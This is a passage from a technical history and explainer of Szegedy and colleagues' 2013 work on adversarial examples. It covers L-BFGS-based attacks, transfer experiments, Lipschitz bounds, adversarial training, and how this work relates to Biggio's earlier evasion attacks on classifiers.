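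The restatements also measure the change differently, perhaps because the original penalty formula has only |r|, with no norm specified. Carlini and Wagner and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* use the squared Euclidean length. Squaring doesn't affect which successful image is nearest, but it changes the value of c that finds it, from 2 to 5 in the example. It also removes the plain length's kink at r = 0, the natural starting point, which matters because a method that relies on gradients needs a smooth function.

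*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) measures the size of a change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel instead of by its Euclidean length, which makes it a different problem. By that measure, changing one pixel of a digit by 0.1 counts the same as changing all 784 by 0.1, while the Euclidean lengths of these two changes are 0.1 and 2.8. The review also calls the penalty version convex, but with a neural network's loss it generally isn't.

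### Newton's method and its matrix

For each c, the attacker still has to minimise a function of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. The gradient gives the direction in which the function falls fastest, but not how far to move. Newton's method gets the distance from the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. It approximates the function by a parabola with the same slope and curvature, then steps to the parabola's lowest point. The step is −slope/curvature.

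In the one-pixel example with c = 2, the slope just to the right of r = 0 is −0.76 and the curvature is 3.42, so the first step goes to r = 0.222. The second step lands within 0.0001 of the correct answer, 0.2.

With n pixels, the curvature is an n × n matrix called the Hessian. Its entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the slope along pixel i changes as pixel j changes. The Newton step p is the solution to the linear equations Hp = −∇F, where H is the Hessian and ∇F is the gradient of F, the function being minimised.

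The Hessian is symmetric, so for an image with n values it has n(n + 1)/2 different entries. A digit needs 307,720 of them, which is manageable. The photographs that Tabacof and Valle attacked had 221 by 221 pixels with three colour values each, or 146,523 values. The Hessian for one of these photographs would have 10.7 billion different entries and take about 86 gigabytes just to store, at 8 bytes per number.

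### What L-BFGS stores instead

Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients that the optimiser already computes. In the example, the slope rose by 0.848, from −0.760 to 0.088, as r went from 0 to 0.222, so the estimated curvature is 0.848/0.222, or about 3.82. The exact curvature at r = 0.222 is 3.99. Using the estimate instead, the next step lands at 0.199, almost as close to the minimum as the step from Newton's method.

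The best-known quasi-Newton method is BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It estimates the whole inverse Hessian, which is as large as the Hessian itself, from pairs of vectors. Each pair consists of a step, s, and the change in the gradient that it caused, y. In 1980 Nocedal, in *Updating Quasi-Newton Matrices With Limited Storage*, proposed keeping only the most recent pairs and never writing out the matrix. When the storage is full, the newest pair replaces the oldest. In 1989 Liu and Nocedal, in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, named the method L-BFGS, with the L standing for "limited memory".

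According to the textbook chapter *Large-Scale Unconstrained Optimization*, 3 to 20 pairs are often enough. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs, which takes 4.4 million numbers for one of their photographs instead of 10.7 billion.

A procedure called the two-loop recursion turns the current gradient into a step:

1. Copy the gradient into a vector q.
2. Go through the stored pairs from newest to oldest. For each pair i, compute aᵢ = (sᵢ·q)/(sᵢ·yᵢ), store it, and subtract aᵢyᵢ from q.
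3. Multiply what remains of q by a single number, (s·y)/(y·y) for the newest pair, and call the result z. This number is a rough estimate of the inverse curvature.
4. Go through the pairs again from oldest to newest. For each one, compute bᵢ = (yᵢ·z)/(sᵢ·yᵢ) and add (aᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ to z.
5. Move in the direction −z, with a step length that lowers the function sufficiently.

Suppose there is only one stored pair, a step s and the change y it made in the gradient. If the current gradient is a times y, going back by a times s should bring the gradient to zero. In the example, the slope at 0.222 is 0.088, or 0.104 times the earlier change of 0.848. The optimiser therefore goes back by 0.104 × 0.222, or 0.023, and arrives at 0.199 again. Nothing is left of q in step 3 because the example has only one direction. An image has thousands of possible directions, and a few stored pairs can describe only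 a few of them, so the optimiser has to use the rough estimate for the rest.

The recursion takes about 4mn multiplications for m pairs and n pixel values. For 15 pairs and a photograph of the size above, that is 8.8 million, much less work than computing the gradient of a large network. The main weakness of L-BFGS is slow convergence when the curvature differs greatly from one direction to another.

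### Keeping every pixel within its limits

L-BFGS in this form does not limit pixel values, so a step may take some pixels below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). One could reset those pixels to the nearest limit after each step. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly when an optimiser has a complicated update rule, because resetting the pixels changes where the next step starts and the optimiser does not account for the change.

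Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, built the limits into the method itself. Later citations usually include Zhu as a fourth author, and the program is known as L-BFGS-B. Carlini and Wagner name it as the optimiser behind earlier attacks. Each round has four stages:

1. Use the gradient and the stored pairs to build a quadratic model of the function around the current image.
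2. Move in the direction of steepest descent. Whenever a pixel reaches 0 or 1, hold it there and continue with the others. Stop at the first point on this bent path where the model stops falling.
3. Keep the pixels that are now at a limit fixed, and minimise the model over the remaining ones. If the result would take any of these past a limit, shorten the move.
4. Search along the straight line from the old image to the new one for a point that lowers the real function sufficiently. Compute the gradient there and store the new pair.

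A pixel that reaches its limit in one round can leave it in the next, because the second stage starts afresh each round. In the one-pixel example with c = 0.1, the pixel reaches 1 in the first round. The slope there is still −0.38, so the function would fall further if the pixel could get brighter. The optimiser holds it at 1, and there are no other pixels to change.

A network's loss can also curve downwards, so that the slope gets steeper along the step. The product s·y is then negative, and using the pair could send the next step uphill. Byrd and colleagues discard any pair whose product is not clearly positive, which keeps the estimated curvature positive in every direction and ensures that each step starts out downhill.

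Byrd and colleagues tested their algorithm on problems with at most 2,000 variables, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph. They recommended it for large problems whose Hessian is dense and unavailable, as it is for someone attacking a network. The optimiser's own work in each round grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, except for the step that sorts them by when they would reach their limits.

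Box constraints still allow brightness values that an ordinary image file can't store, because it has only 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier attacks had mostly ignored this. It matters when the changes are very small, because rounding to the nearest level erases any change of less than about 0.002 to a pixel that started on a level.

### What the method guarantees

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would find the exact solution if the loss were convex, but finds an approximation for neural networks. The loss in the one-pixel example is convex, so the method finds the nearest image.

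With more than two labels, a convex loss doesn't guarantee that the method finds the nearest image with the target label. Suppose an image has two pixels at 0.3, and the attacker changes them by r₁ and r₂. The target label has a score of 0, the current label 1 − 10r₁ and a third label −10r₂, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary. But the cross-entropy also falls when the third label becomes less likely, so the method raises the second pixel as well, by 0.057. The total change has a length of 0.115 instead of 0.1. A convex loss does guarantee the nearest image if an image has the target label exactly when its loss is below some fixed value, as with two labels and cross-entropy.

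With a neural network, L-BFGS may also stop at a local minimum. Even an optimiser that found the true minimum could miss the nearest image. Suppose there are three options: no change, with a loss of 1.2; a change of 0.2 that just reaches the target label, with a loss of 0.69; and a change of 0.3, with a loss of 0.05. The change of 0.2 is better than no change only if c is below 2.55, and better than the larger change only if c is above 6.4. No value of c meets both conditions, so the search jumps from no change to a change of 0.3.

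An attacker can check any image the method produces by running the network on it. If the network gives it the target label, its distance from the original is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest image with that label. A failed search doesn't rule out a nearby image with that label, because a better optimiser might find one.

There may also be no such image. Liang and Samavi write that one is guaranteed to exist if the loss is sufficiently differentiable, but this only guarantees that the function has a minimum somewhere in the box. The classifier may still not assign the attacker's target label to the image at that minimum. If the target probability in the one-pixel example were 1/(1 + e^−(4x − 5)), even a white pixel would only raise it to 27%.

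### What it costs to attack one image

An attack adjusts far fewer numbers than training does, which made it practical for Tabacof and Valle to use a method that uses curvature. They had between 784 and 146,523 pixel values to optimise, while networks of the time had up to hundreds of millions of weights.

The method is slow mainly because it takes so many iterations. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 for each value of C, so trying ten values could take 1,500. Each iteration needs at least one pass forwards through the network and one backwards to compute the gradient. They saved time by starting each search from the change they had found for the previous value of C. The one-step attack that other researchers proposed in 2014 needs only one gradient per image, although it doesn't look for the smallest change.

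*DeepFool* (2015) introduced a faster attack that looks for small changes. Wiyatno and colleagues report that it was more than 30 times as fast as the L-BFGS method and found slightly smaller changes. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because it accepts any wrong label, and the nearest wrong label is usually closer than one the attacker picked in advance.

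## What the first experiments on deep networks showed

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings in their 2013 paper. The first concerned whether a single hidden unit in a network responds to something a person could name, and the second concerned adversarial examples.

### Random directions and single units

Researchers had tried to interpret a hidden unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions. They chose a random vector v and looked for the images with the highest value of φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x. This product mixes all the units in random proportions. In AlexNet, the images that most strongly activated one unit showed white flowers, and those that scored highest along one random direction showed white dogs. Digits gave similar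 results. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that single units have no special status.

The evidence in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* was a few rows of pictures, which the researchers judged by eye without comparing them with randomly chosen images. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, objected that people are very good at finding meaning in random groupings. In one psychology experiment, people found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words.

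In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units matched instead of judging the units by eye. They compared each of the 256 units in an AlexNet layer with photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit. They then rotated the layer's axes at random, making each new "unit" a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but it cut the number of matched concepts by 80%. Single units therefore seem to be special, at least in that layer. The activation function is a likely reason, since it acts on each unit separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation made an ordinary image network less interpretable, but not a version without the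 activation function.

The missing comparison is still a problem in interpretability research. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a language model's activations into meaningful directions. Autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90.

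### Photographs relabelled as ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples for the photographs that AlexNet mistook for ostriches. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical pixel changed by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an image file. The paper shows the changes magnified ten times. The researchers said they chose the pictures at random and did not select the best ones afterwards.

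They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They had kept its layers unchanged and added a classifier on top that decided only whether an image showed a car. Small changes to the images made it miss cars it had recognised before.

The authors write that they succeeded for every network and every image they tried. But for the two large networks, the paper gives only pictures and that one average. Nearly all its measurements come from MNIST.

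### Six digit classifiers

The main MNIST experiment used six classifiers. Three were linear, with a softmax applied directly to weighted sums of the pixels, and differed only in the strength of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth had one layer of 400 units, first trained as an autoencoder to reconstruct its input, followed by a softmax. For each classifier, the researchers altered training images until it got all of them wrong.

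| Classifier | Error on clean test images | Average distortion at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, 100-100 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200-200 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits almost unreadable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The two 100- and 200-unit networks misclassified at most 5% of images with noise of standard deviation 0.3, which is about five times as large as the distortions that made them misclassify every image. The attack therefore depends mainly on the particular pattern of the change rather than its size.

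The attack also fooled the linear classifiers. The one with the least weight decay took about as much distortion to fool as the networks did, so adversarial examples do not require depth or even a hidden layer. More weight decay raised the required distortion from 0.062 to 0.14, but the classifier that was hardest to fool also misclassified a fifth of the clean test images.

### Transfer from one model to another

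Szegedy and colleagues then tested the images altered for one classifier on the other five. The paper lists the resulting error rates separately from each classifier's errors on clean training images. The table below shows them together, because a classifier that already misclassifies 21% of clean images will also misclassify many altered ones.

| Images altered to fool | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
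|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (clean images)* | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
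| *Noise of 0.1* | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Transfer ranged from 2% to 87%, but in 17 of the 30 pairings the altered images raised the error by less than 10 percentage points over clean images. Images made for the 100-100 network had no effect on the linear classifier with λ = 1. Differences of two or three points mean little, since noise of 0.1 apparently made two of the linear classifiers more accurate.

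Most of the large rises came from images made for the two linear classifiers with strong weight decay, and these images were also the most distorted. The 87%, for example, is the rate at which images made for the linear classifier with λ = 0.01 fooled the very similar one with λ = 0.0001, which a smaller change would have fooled. In the opposite direction, the rate was 11.7%, barely above the 10% for clean images.

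However, the size of the changes doesn't fully explain why they carried over to a quite different kind of model. The images made for the linear classifier with λ = 0.01 had an average distortion of 0.1, and they fooled the two networks 36% and 27% of the time. Random noise of the same size fooled them 0% of the time.

### Transfer between separate training sets

Classifiers might share mistakes only because they learned from the same images. To rule this out, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. On the first half they trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half they trained network C, which had the same layer sizes as A. This time they altered test images, which none of the networks had seen. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the clean test images.

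| Altered for | Tested on | Training data | Smallest change, about 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

Networks A and C are the same size but have different training data. C misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool A, while noise of about the same size produced an error rate of 2.4%. The effect is small and may be based on few images. All six rates for the smallest change are whole multiples of 1/256 to the precision printed, which suggests that the authors tested 256 images. If so, C misclassified 15 altered images, and it would have misclassified about five of those without any attack.

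Enlarging the changes gave a much stronger result. At a distortion of 0.1, images made for A fooled C 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise. The L-BFGS method searches for the smallest change that works, so the image ends up just across the boundary of the network it was made for. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, and a longer step in the same direction often crosses that boundary too. The gradient attack on PDF detectors, which pushed the score as low as it could, had also transferred well.

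The printed description of the enlargement contains two slips. It gives the new image as

x + 0.1 (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂,

where x′ is the original adversarial example. With the ordinary Euclidean length, the whole change would have a length of 0.1. Spread over 784 pixels, that is a distortion of 0.1/√784, or about 0.0036, which would shrink the change to about a seventeenth of its size. The formula makes sense only if the norm is the root-mean-square change per pixel. The text also calls the step from 0.06 to 0.1 an increase of 40%, when it is 67%. Neither slip affects the error rates. But because the formula gives every image the same distortion, it enlarges the smallest changes most, and it doesn't keep pixels between black and white.

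*Intriguing properties of neural networks* concluded that adversarial examples still fool networks trained on other data, though much less effectively. Later work supports this and shows that the effect depends heavily on how much the images are changed. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained models on five separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits and altered images in one step, changing pixels by up to 0.3. At least 49% of the images made for one deep network fooled another. Between logistic regression models, which are linear, the figure was more than 94%.

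All these rates count any wrong answer as a success. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites a large comparison of deep networks in which images altered for targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer, did not transfer between architectures. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether a photograph altered so that AlexNet labeled it an ostrich would get the same label from another network.

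### How much each layer can amplify a change

The paper then asks how such small changes can have such large effects. Each layer of a network may amplify a change in its input, and the next layer may amplify the result. The authors looked for a limit on this. A layer φₖ has a Lipschitz bound Lₖ if

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for every input x and every change r.

In words, the output never changes by more than Lₖ times as much as the input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and then replaces negative values with zero, Lₖ can be the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Replacing negative values with zero never increases the distance between two points, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, though the matrix is enormous, and the authors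 used Fourier transforms to find its largest singular value. The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers with weights were:

| Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Conv. 5 | Full 1 | Full 2 | Full 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.12 | 4 | 4 |

Each layer acts on the output of the previous one, so the bounds multiply. Their product, which the paper doesn't give, is about 790,000. According to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), this analysis was the first to give such an upper bound for a neural network.

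A bound of 790,000 means only that the network can't amplify a change by more than that. The true maximum may be far lower, because the network reaches the product of its layers' bounds only if every layer stretches the change it receives as much as it can. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, each layer has a bound of 10 and the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged. In real networks, too, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

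Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the layer-by-layer bound with the actual amplification in the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the layer bounds was 2,510, but when they calculated the greatest possible amplification of a tiny change to each of 500 photographs, the highest value was 1.44. The first layer's bound was 0.26, so that layer shrinks every change. Szegedy and colleagues had inferred from a bound of 2.75 in their own copy that instability can begin in the first layer, but this evidently depends on the copy. Although the convolutional layers amplified changes only modestly, Zou and colleagues could still fool the network by moving photographs in their most sensitive direction, with changes of around 1% of the image's overall size.

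Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant, rather than a bound, is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. For a version of AlexNet with another set of weights, their refined method lowered the bound from 36 million to about 5 million.

Even the exact constant wouldn't be enough to determine whether a network is vulnerable. Multiplying all the weights and offsets of the last layer by 10 makes the constant ten times as large, but every label stays the same and every adversarial example still works. Dividing them by a million would make the constant tiny without making the network any safer. Szegedy and colleagues were right to warn that large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist. They added that small bounds guarantee there are none, but this is true only if the bound is small enough relative to the winning label's lead over the others.

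Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the comparison as a formula. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, no change shorter than

m / (√2 L)

can alter the label. With a lead of 10 and L = 790,000, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.000009. The ostrich attack's average distortion of 0.0065 corresponds to a length of about 2.5 on a colour photograph of the size AlexNet takes. So the guarantee would stop at less than a 250,000th of the change that the attack needed, and it says nothing about what happens in between. Shalizi had a related complaint in 2014, that the Lipschitz constant describes the network as a whole, whereas an adversarial example depends on what happens around one image.

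The analysis has lasted longer as a way to build networks than as an explanation of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Many researchers now design every layer to have a bound of 1, which keeps the product of the bounds at 1 at any depth, and train the network to give the correct class a large lead over the others. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and obtained robustness guarantees for ImageNet photographs.

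### Training on adversarial examples

One could train a network on the inputs in its blind spots, with their correct labels. The authors compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision method that adds the examples a model gets most wrong to its training set. They tried it on a 100-100 network for MNIST. During training they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones made for the current network, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data.

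| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 1.6% |
| Dropout | about 1.3% |
| Weight decay and adversarial examples | below 1.2% |

Dropout, the standard remedy for overfitting at the time, switches off random units during training. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the gap between 1.3% and 1.2% is about 10 images, which could easily be chance. The gain over weight decay alone is about 40 images, which is harder to attribute to chance.

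Training on adversarial examples helped only when the authors also made such examples for the hidden layers. For each layer, they searched for small changes to its output that would make the rest of the network fail, then trained the layers above on the altered outputs. They kept a separate pool of examples for every layer and trained the layers in turn. Examples made for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those made for the input or the lower layers. The authors called this a first observation and planned a systematic comparison.

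Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, soon made part of that comparison and called the results inconsistent. The 100-100 network had sigmoid units, whose outputs can't exceed 1. In networks whose units have no upper limit on their output, training made the activations so large that a small change to them no longer mattered, and attacking the input usually worked better.

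The 2013 experiment measured error only on clean images, so it showed that training on adversarial examples can improve ordinary accuracy, but not whether it makes a network harder to fool. Shalizi suspected that the training might just move the adversarial examples elsewhere. Testing this would have required many more runs of L-BFGS, which was already too slow to make such training practical. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much faster attack and measured error on both clean and attacked images. Adversarial training lowered the clean test error of one type of network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version reached 0.78%. It also cut the error on digits altered by the same kind of attack used in training from 89.4% to 17.9%.

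### Rare inputs close to every image

A network that classifies more than 98% of new digits correctly seems to have learned the task, yet every digit tried had a nearly identical copy that the network misclassified. Many learning methods rely on the assumption that inputs very close to a training example deserve the same label, which is nearly always true for images. The networks violated this assumption by giving different labels to some nearby inputs, which ordinary testing never included.

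Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability. A test set would almost never contain one, and random sampling around an image would rarely find one, which fits the weak effect of noise. They also supposed that the pockets are so densely spread that virtually every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

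The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true of these networks. Their scores change continuously, so if the correct label is ahead by any amount, some small region around the image contains no adversarial examples. The paper's own Lipschitz bounds imply such a region. Similarly, an adversarial example with a clear lead for the wrong label is surrounded by images that are also misclassified, whereas every interval around a rational number contains irrational ones. The looser version of the guess, that the pockets are small, rare and everywhere, could still have been right. The authors said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur, and Goodfellow, Szegedy and Shlens rejected the idea of scattered pockets a year later.

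## Whether two research communities made the same discovery

In their 2017 history of the field, Biggio and Roli objected to a growing number of papers that treated 2014 as the year adversarial machine learning began. They argued that deep learning researchers had independently rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew.

Biggio and Roli are plainly right about the date. Researchers had been evading spam filters since 2004. In 2007 the machine learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments, and by 2017 AISec, a workshop on AI and security, was in its tenth year. The charge of rediscovery is harder to judge, because it depends on what Szegedy and colleagues discovered. They point out that the 2013 evasion paper had already used the gradient of a trained model with respect to its input, had attacked neural networks and MNIST digits, and had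 shown that attacks transfer from a surrogate to a target. These points are all true, but some support their case less than they first appear to.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Both groups found their altered inputs by differentiating a trained model's output with respect to its input. Biggio and colleagues named L-BFGS as a suitable optimiser three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted a paper that used it.

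Both groups moved inputs along a classifier's gradient, but neither was the first to do so, so the shared method doesn't settle who discovered what. Golland had done it in 2002 with hippocampus shapes, and Biggio and colleagues credit that work as their inspiration. If the method were the discovery, Golland would have made it first, while trying to explain a classifier rather than make it fail.

The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues introduced an attack that could be used on any classifier with a differentiable score, however many layers it had. Earlier work on evasion had covered only linear classifiers and classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, one of them convex. If Biggio and colleagues had run their algorithm on AlexNet in September 2013, they would very probably have found adversarial examples. But they did not try it on a deep network, and little in their results suggested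 what would happen if they did.

### Digits, malware and photographs

Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear SVM that classified digits and neural networks with one hidden layer that sorted PDF files by keyword counts, but they did not attack a neural network that classified digits. Under plain gradient descent, the networks looked more robust than the SVMs. A reader of the paper that autumn would have had little reason to suspect that an invisible change to a photograph could make an accurate image network mistake it for something completely different.

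The work of Szegedy and colleagues became famous for changes too small to see, but on digits their changes were not obviously smaller than those of the 2013 attack. That earlier attack could alter a digit by an average of 0.025 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues reported a distortion of about 0.06 for their networks with two hidden layers. These figures don't show which attack changed the digits less, because they use different measures, and an uneven change has a higher distortion than its plain average suggests. Szegedy and colleagues' changes to photographs were smaller, with an average distortion of 0.0065, about a tenth of their figure for digits.

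Biggio and colleagues had also published an image that still looked like a 3 but that their SVM classified as a 7, which is an adversarial example by any later definition. They presented it as a toy example and explained that the SVM misclassified the image because the attack had made it too unlike the 3s in its training data. That was a reasonable explanation for a linear classifier trained on 100 images, and few people would have expected such a classifier to understand digits. It is much less satisfying for a network that was trained on more than a million photographs and recognised new ones better than any earlier system.

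Letting the attacker choose the wrong label was also new, although this follows largely from the number of classes. A detector that labels files only "malicious" or "legitimate" has one possible wrong answer for each file, so the attacker has nothing to choose, whereas AlexNet had 999 wrong answers for each photograph. Biggio's group later extended its attack to classifiers with many classes, with one version for causing any error and another for producing a particular wrong label.

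### Transfer through a surrogate

Biggio and Roli describe the 2013 transfer experiment in two incompatible ways. In one passage they credit it with first showing that attacks transfer between learning algorithms, but in another they call it a test of the same algorithm trained on different data. Only the second description fits, because the attacker knew the type of classifier and trained a surrogate of the same type, using an SVM to attack an SVM and a neural network to attack a neural network.

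In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the finding by Szegedy's group that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same adversarial example. Only the part about training data had a precedent. Biggio and colleagues' attack had already transferred between models with separate training data, since they drew the surrogate's 100 files from the test set, which the target had never trained on.

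The transfer of adversarial examples between different kinds of model was new, for instance from a linear classifier to a network with two hidden layers, although most of the transfer rates Szegedy and colleagues measured were low. In the security literature, Šrndić and Laskov used an SVM surrogate to fool a random forest in 2014, a few months after the Szegedy preprint.

The two groups also used the result to answer different questions. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a detector without being able to inspect it. For Szegedy and colleagues, the question was whether adversarial examples were an accident of one network's training, and the transfer they measured suggested that such an accident was not the whole explanation.

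### The nearest mistake and the most confident one

The largest conceptual difference is in what each group minimised. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake, which measures how close an input is to being misclassified. Biggio and colleagues looked for the lowest score reachable with a change of at most d_max, which measures how badly an attacker with that much freedom can fool the classifier.

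With two classes, the two searches agree on whether an attacker can evade the classifier, because the attacker can push the score below zero within d_max exactly when the nearest misclassified input lies within that distance. Both groups were therefore studying the same weakness. But two inputs on the wrong side of the boundary can have very different scores, so the two searches can rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

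Suppose two detectors examine the same malicious file. Each turns a score g into the probability that the file is malicious, 1/(1 + e^−g), and raises an alarm if that probability is above 50%. An attacker can change the file by an amount r, up to 0.5. Detector A then gives the file the score 0.1 − r, and detector B gives it 3 − 10r.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the attack | 52% | 95% |
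| Smallest change that avoids an alarm | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lowest probability within the limit of 0.5 | 40% | 12% |
| Smallest change if the alarm threshold is 30% | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The attacker has to alter the file three times as much to get past B, so B is more robust when measured by the smallest change needed. But A is more robust when measured by the lowest score the attacker can reach within the limit, because it never rates the file as very likely to be harmless. If the defender lowers the alarm threshold to 30%, no permitted change gets the file past A, while a change of 0.38 still gets it past B. Lowering the threshold would also cause more false alarms.

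Confidence also matters when the attacker works on a surrogate. Suppose A and B are surrogates for two real detectors, each of which scores every file 1 higher than its surrogate does. An attacker who stops just past the surrogate's boundary will fail against both real detectors. An attacker who changes the file as much as the limit allows will reach a real score of −1 against B, which is low enough to evade detection, but 0.6 against A, which is not.

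The smallest change still matters, because if the attacker can change the file by only 0.2 and the threshold stays at 50%, A misses the file and B catches it. The right measure for a test depends on how much the attacker can change and how the defender can respond.

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They think minimal changes are suitable for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that a security test should use the most confident errors an attacker can produce. They recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's performance against the size of the permitted change.

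They add that minimal changes can only provide guarantees about an average level of perturbation. This is a fair criticism of a single average such as 0.0065, which can hide wide variation between inputs. For example, an attacker might need to add only 1 keyword to each of five malicious files to evade one detector, but 19 to each of five others, for an average of 10. A second detector might require 8 added keywords for each of the ten files. Its average is worse, but if the attacker can add only 5 keywords per file, it catches all ten files, while the first detector misses five. If the attacker can add 10, the first detector still misses five and the second misses all ten.

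However, the criticism doesn't apply to the minimal changes. Anyone who has the smallest change for each file can count how many fall below each limit and draw the whole curve of missed files. The curve's accuracy depends on the search for those changes, and neither L-BFGS nor gradient descent is certain to find the best attack on a neural network. The list of smallest changes also doesn't show how confident the classifier is in its errors.

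Biggio and Roli give an example from their group's work on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turned each image into a set of features, and an SVM used these to recognise 28 objects. As a defence, the researchers had one version reject any image whose features were far from those of the training images. This stopped attacks that changed the image only slightly. When the attacker could change the image more, its features became indistinguishable from those of the wrong object the attacker had chosen, even though the image still looked nothing like that object, and the defence no longer helped. Testing only the smallest changes would therefore have made the defence look successful.

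### Why the two groups were looking

Biggio's group developed the evasion attack in response to Šrndić and Laskov's claim that a nonlinear SVM was almost impossible to evade, adapting a formulation the group had already used for linear classifiers. The researchers expected someone to try to evade detectors, so they saw the attack's success as a weakness in one kind of detector and were not greatly surprised by what it showed about learning in general.

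According to Biggio and Roli, who cite a talk by Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the group's paper, Szegedy's group had no opponent in mind and was trying to interpret and visualise what deep networks had learned. One way to do this is to find the smallest change that turns an image into another class, which should reveal what the network considers important. The researchers expected to see a different background or an object with a different shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible. This account is second-hand, but it fits the paper's abstract, which opens with the worry that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions".

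Szegedy gave another account of the paper's origin in an interview with Alexandr Wang for the data company Scale AI. Wang said that the paper had presented adversarial examples as a curiosity, whereas people now discuss them mainly as a safety problem. Szegedy replied that the examples had been "lying in my drawer" for more than a year, perhaps almost two, after an initial discovery in 2011. Szegedy and a manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but Szegedy never got round to writing it.

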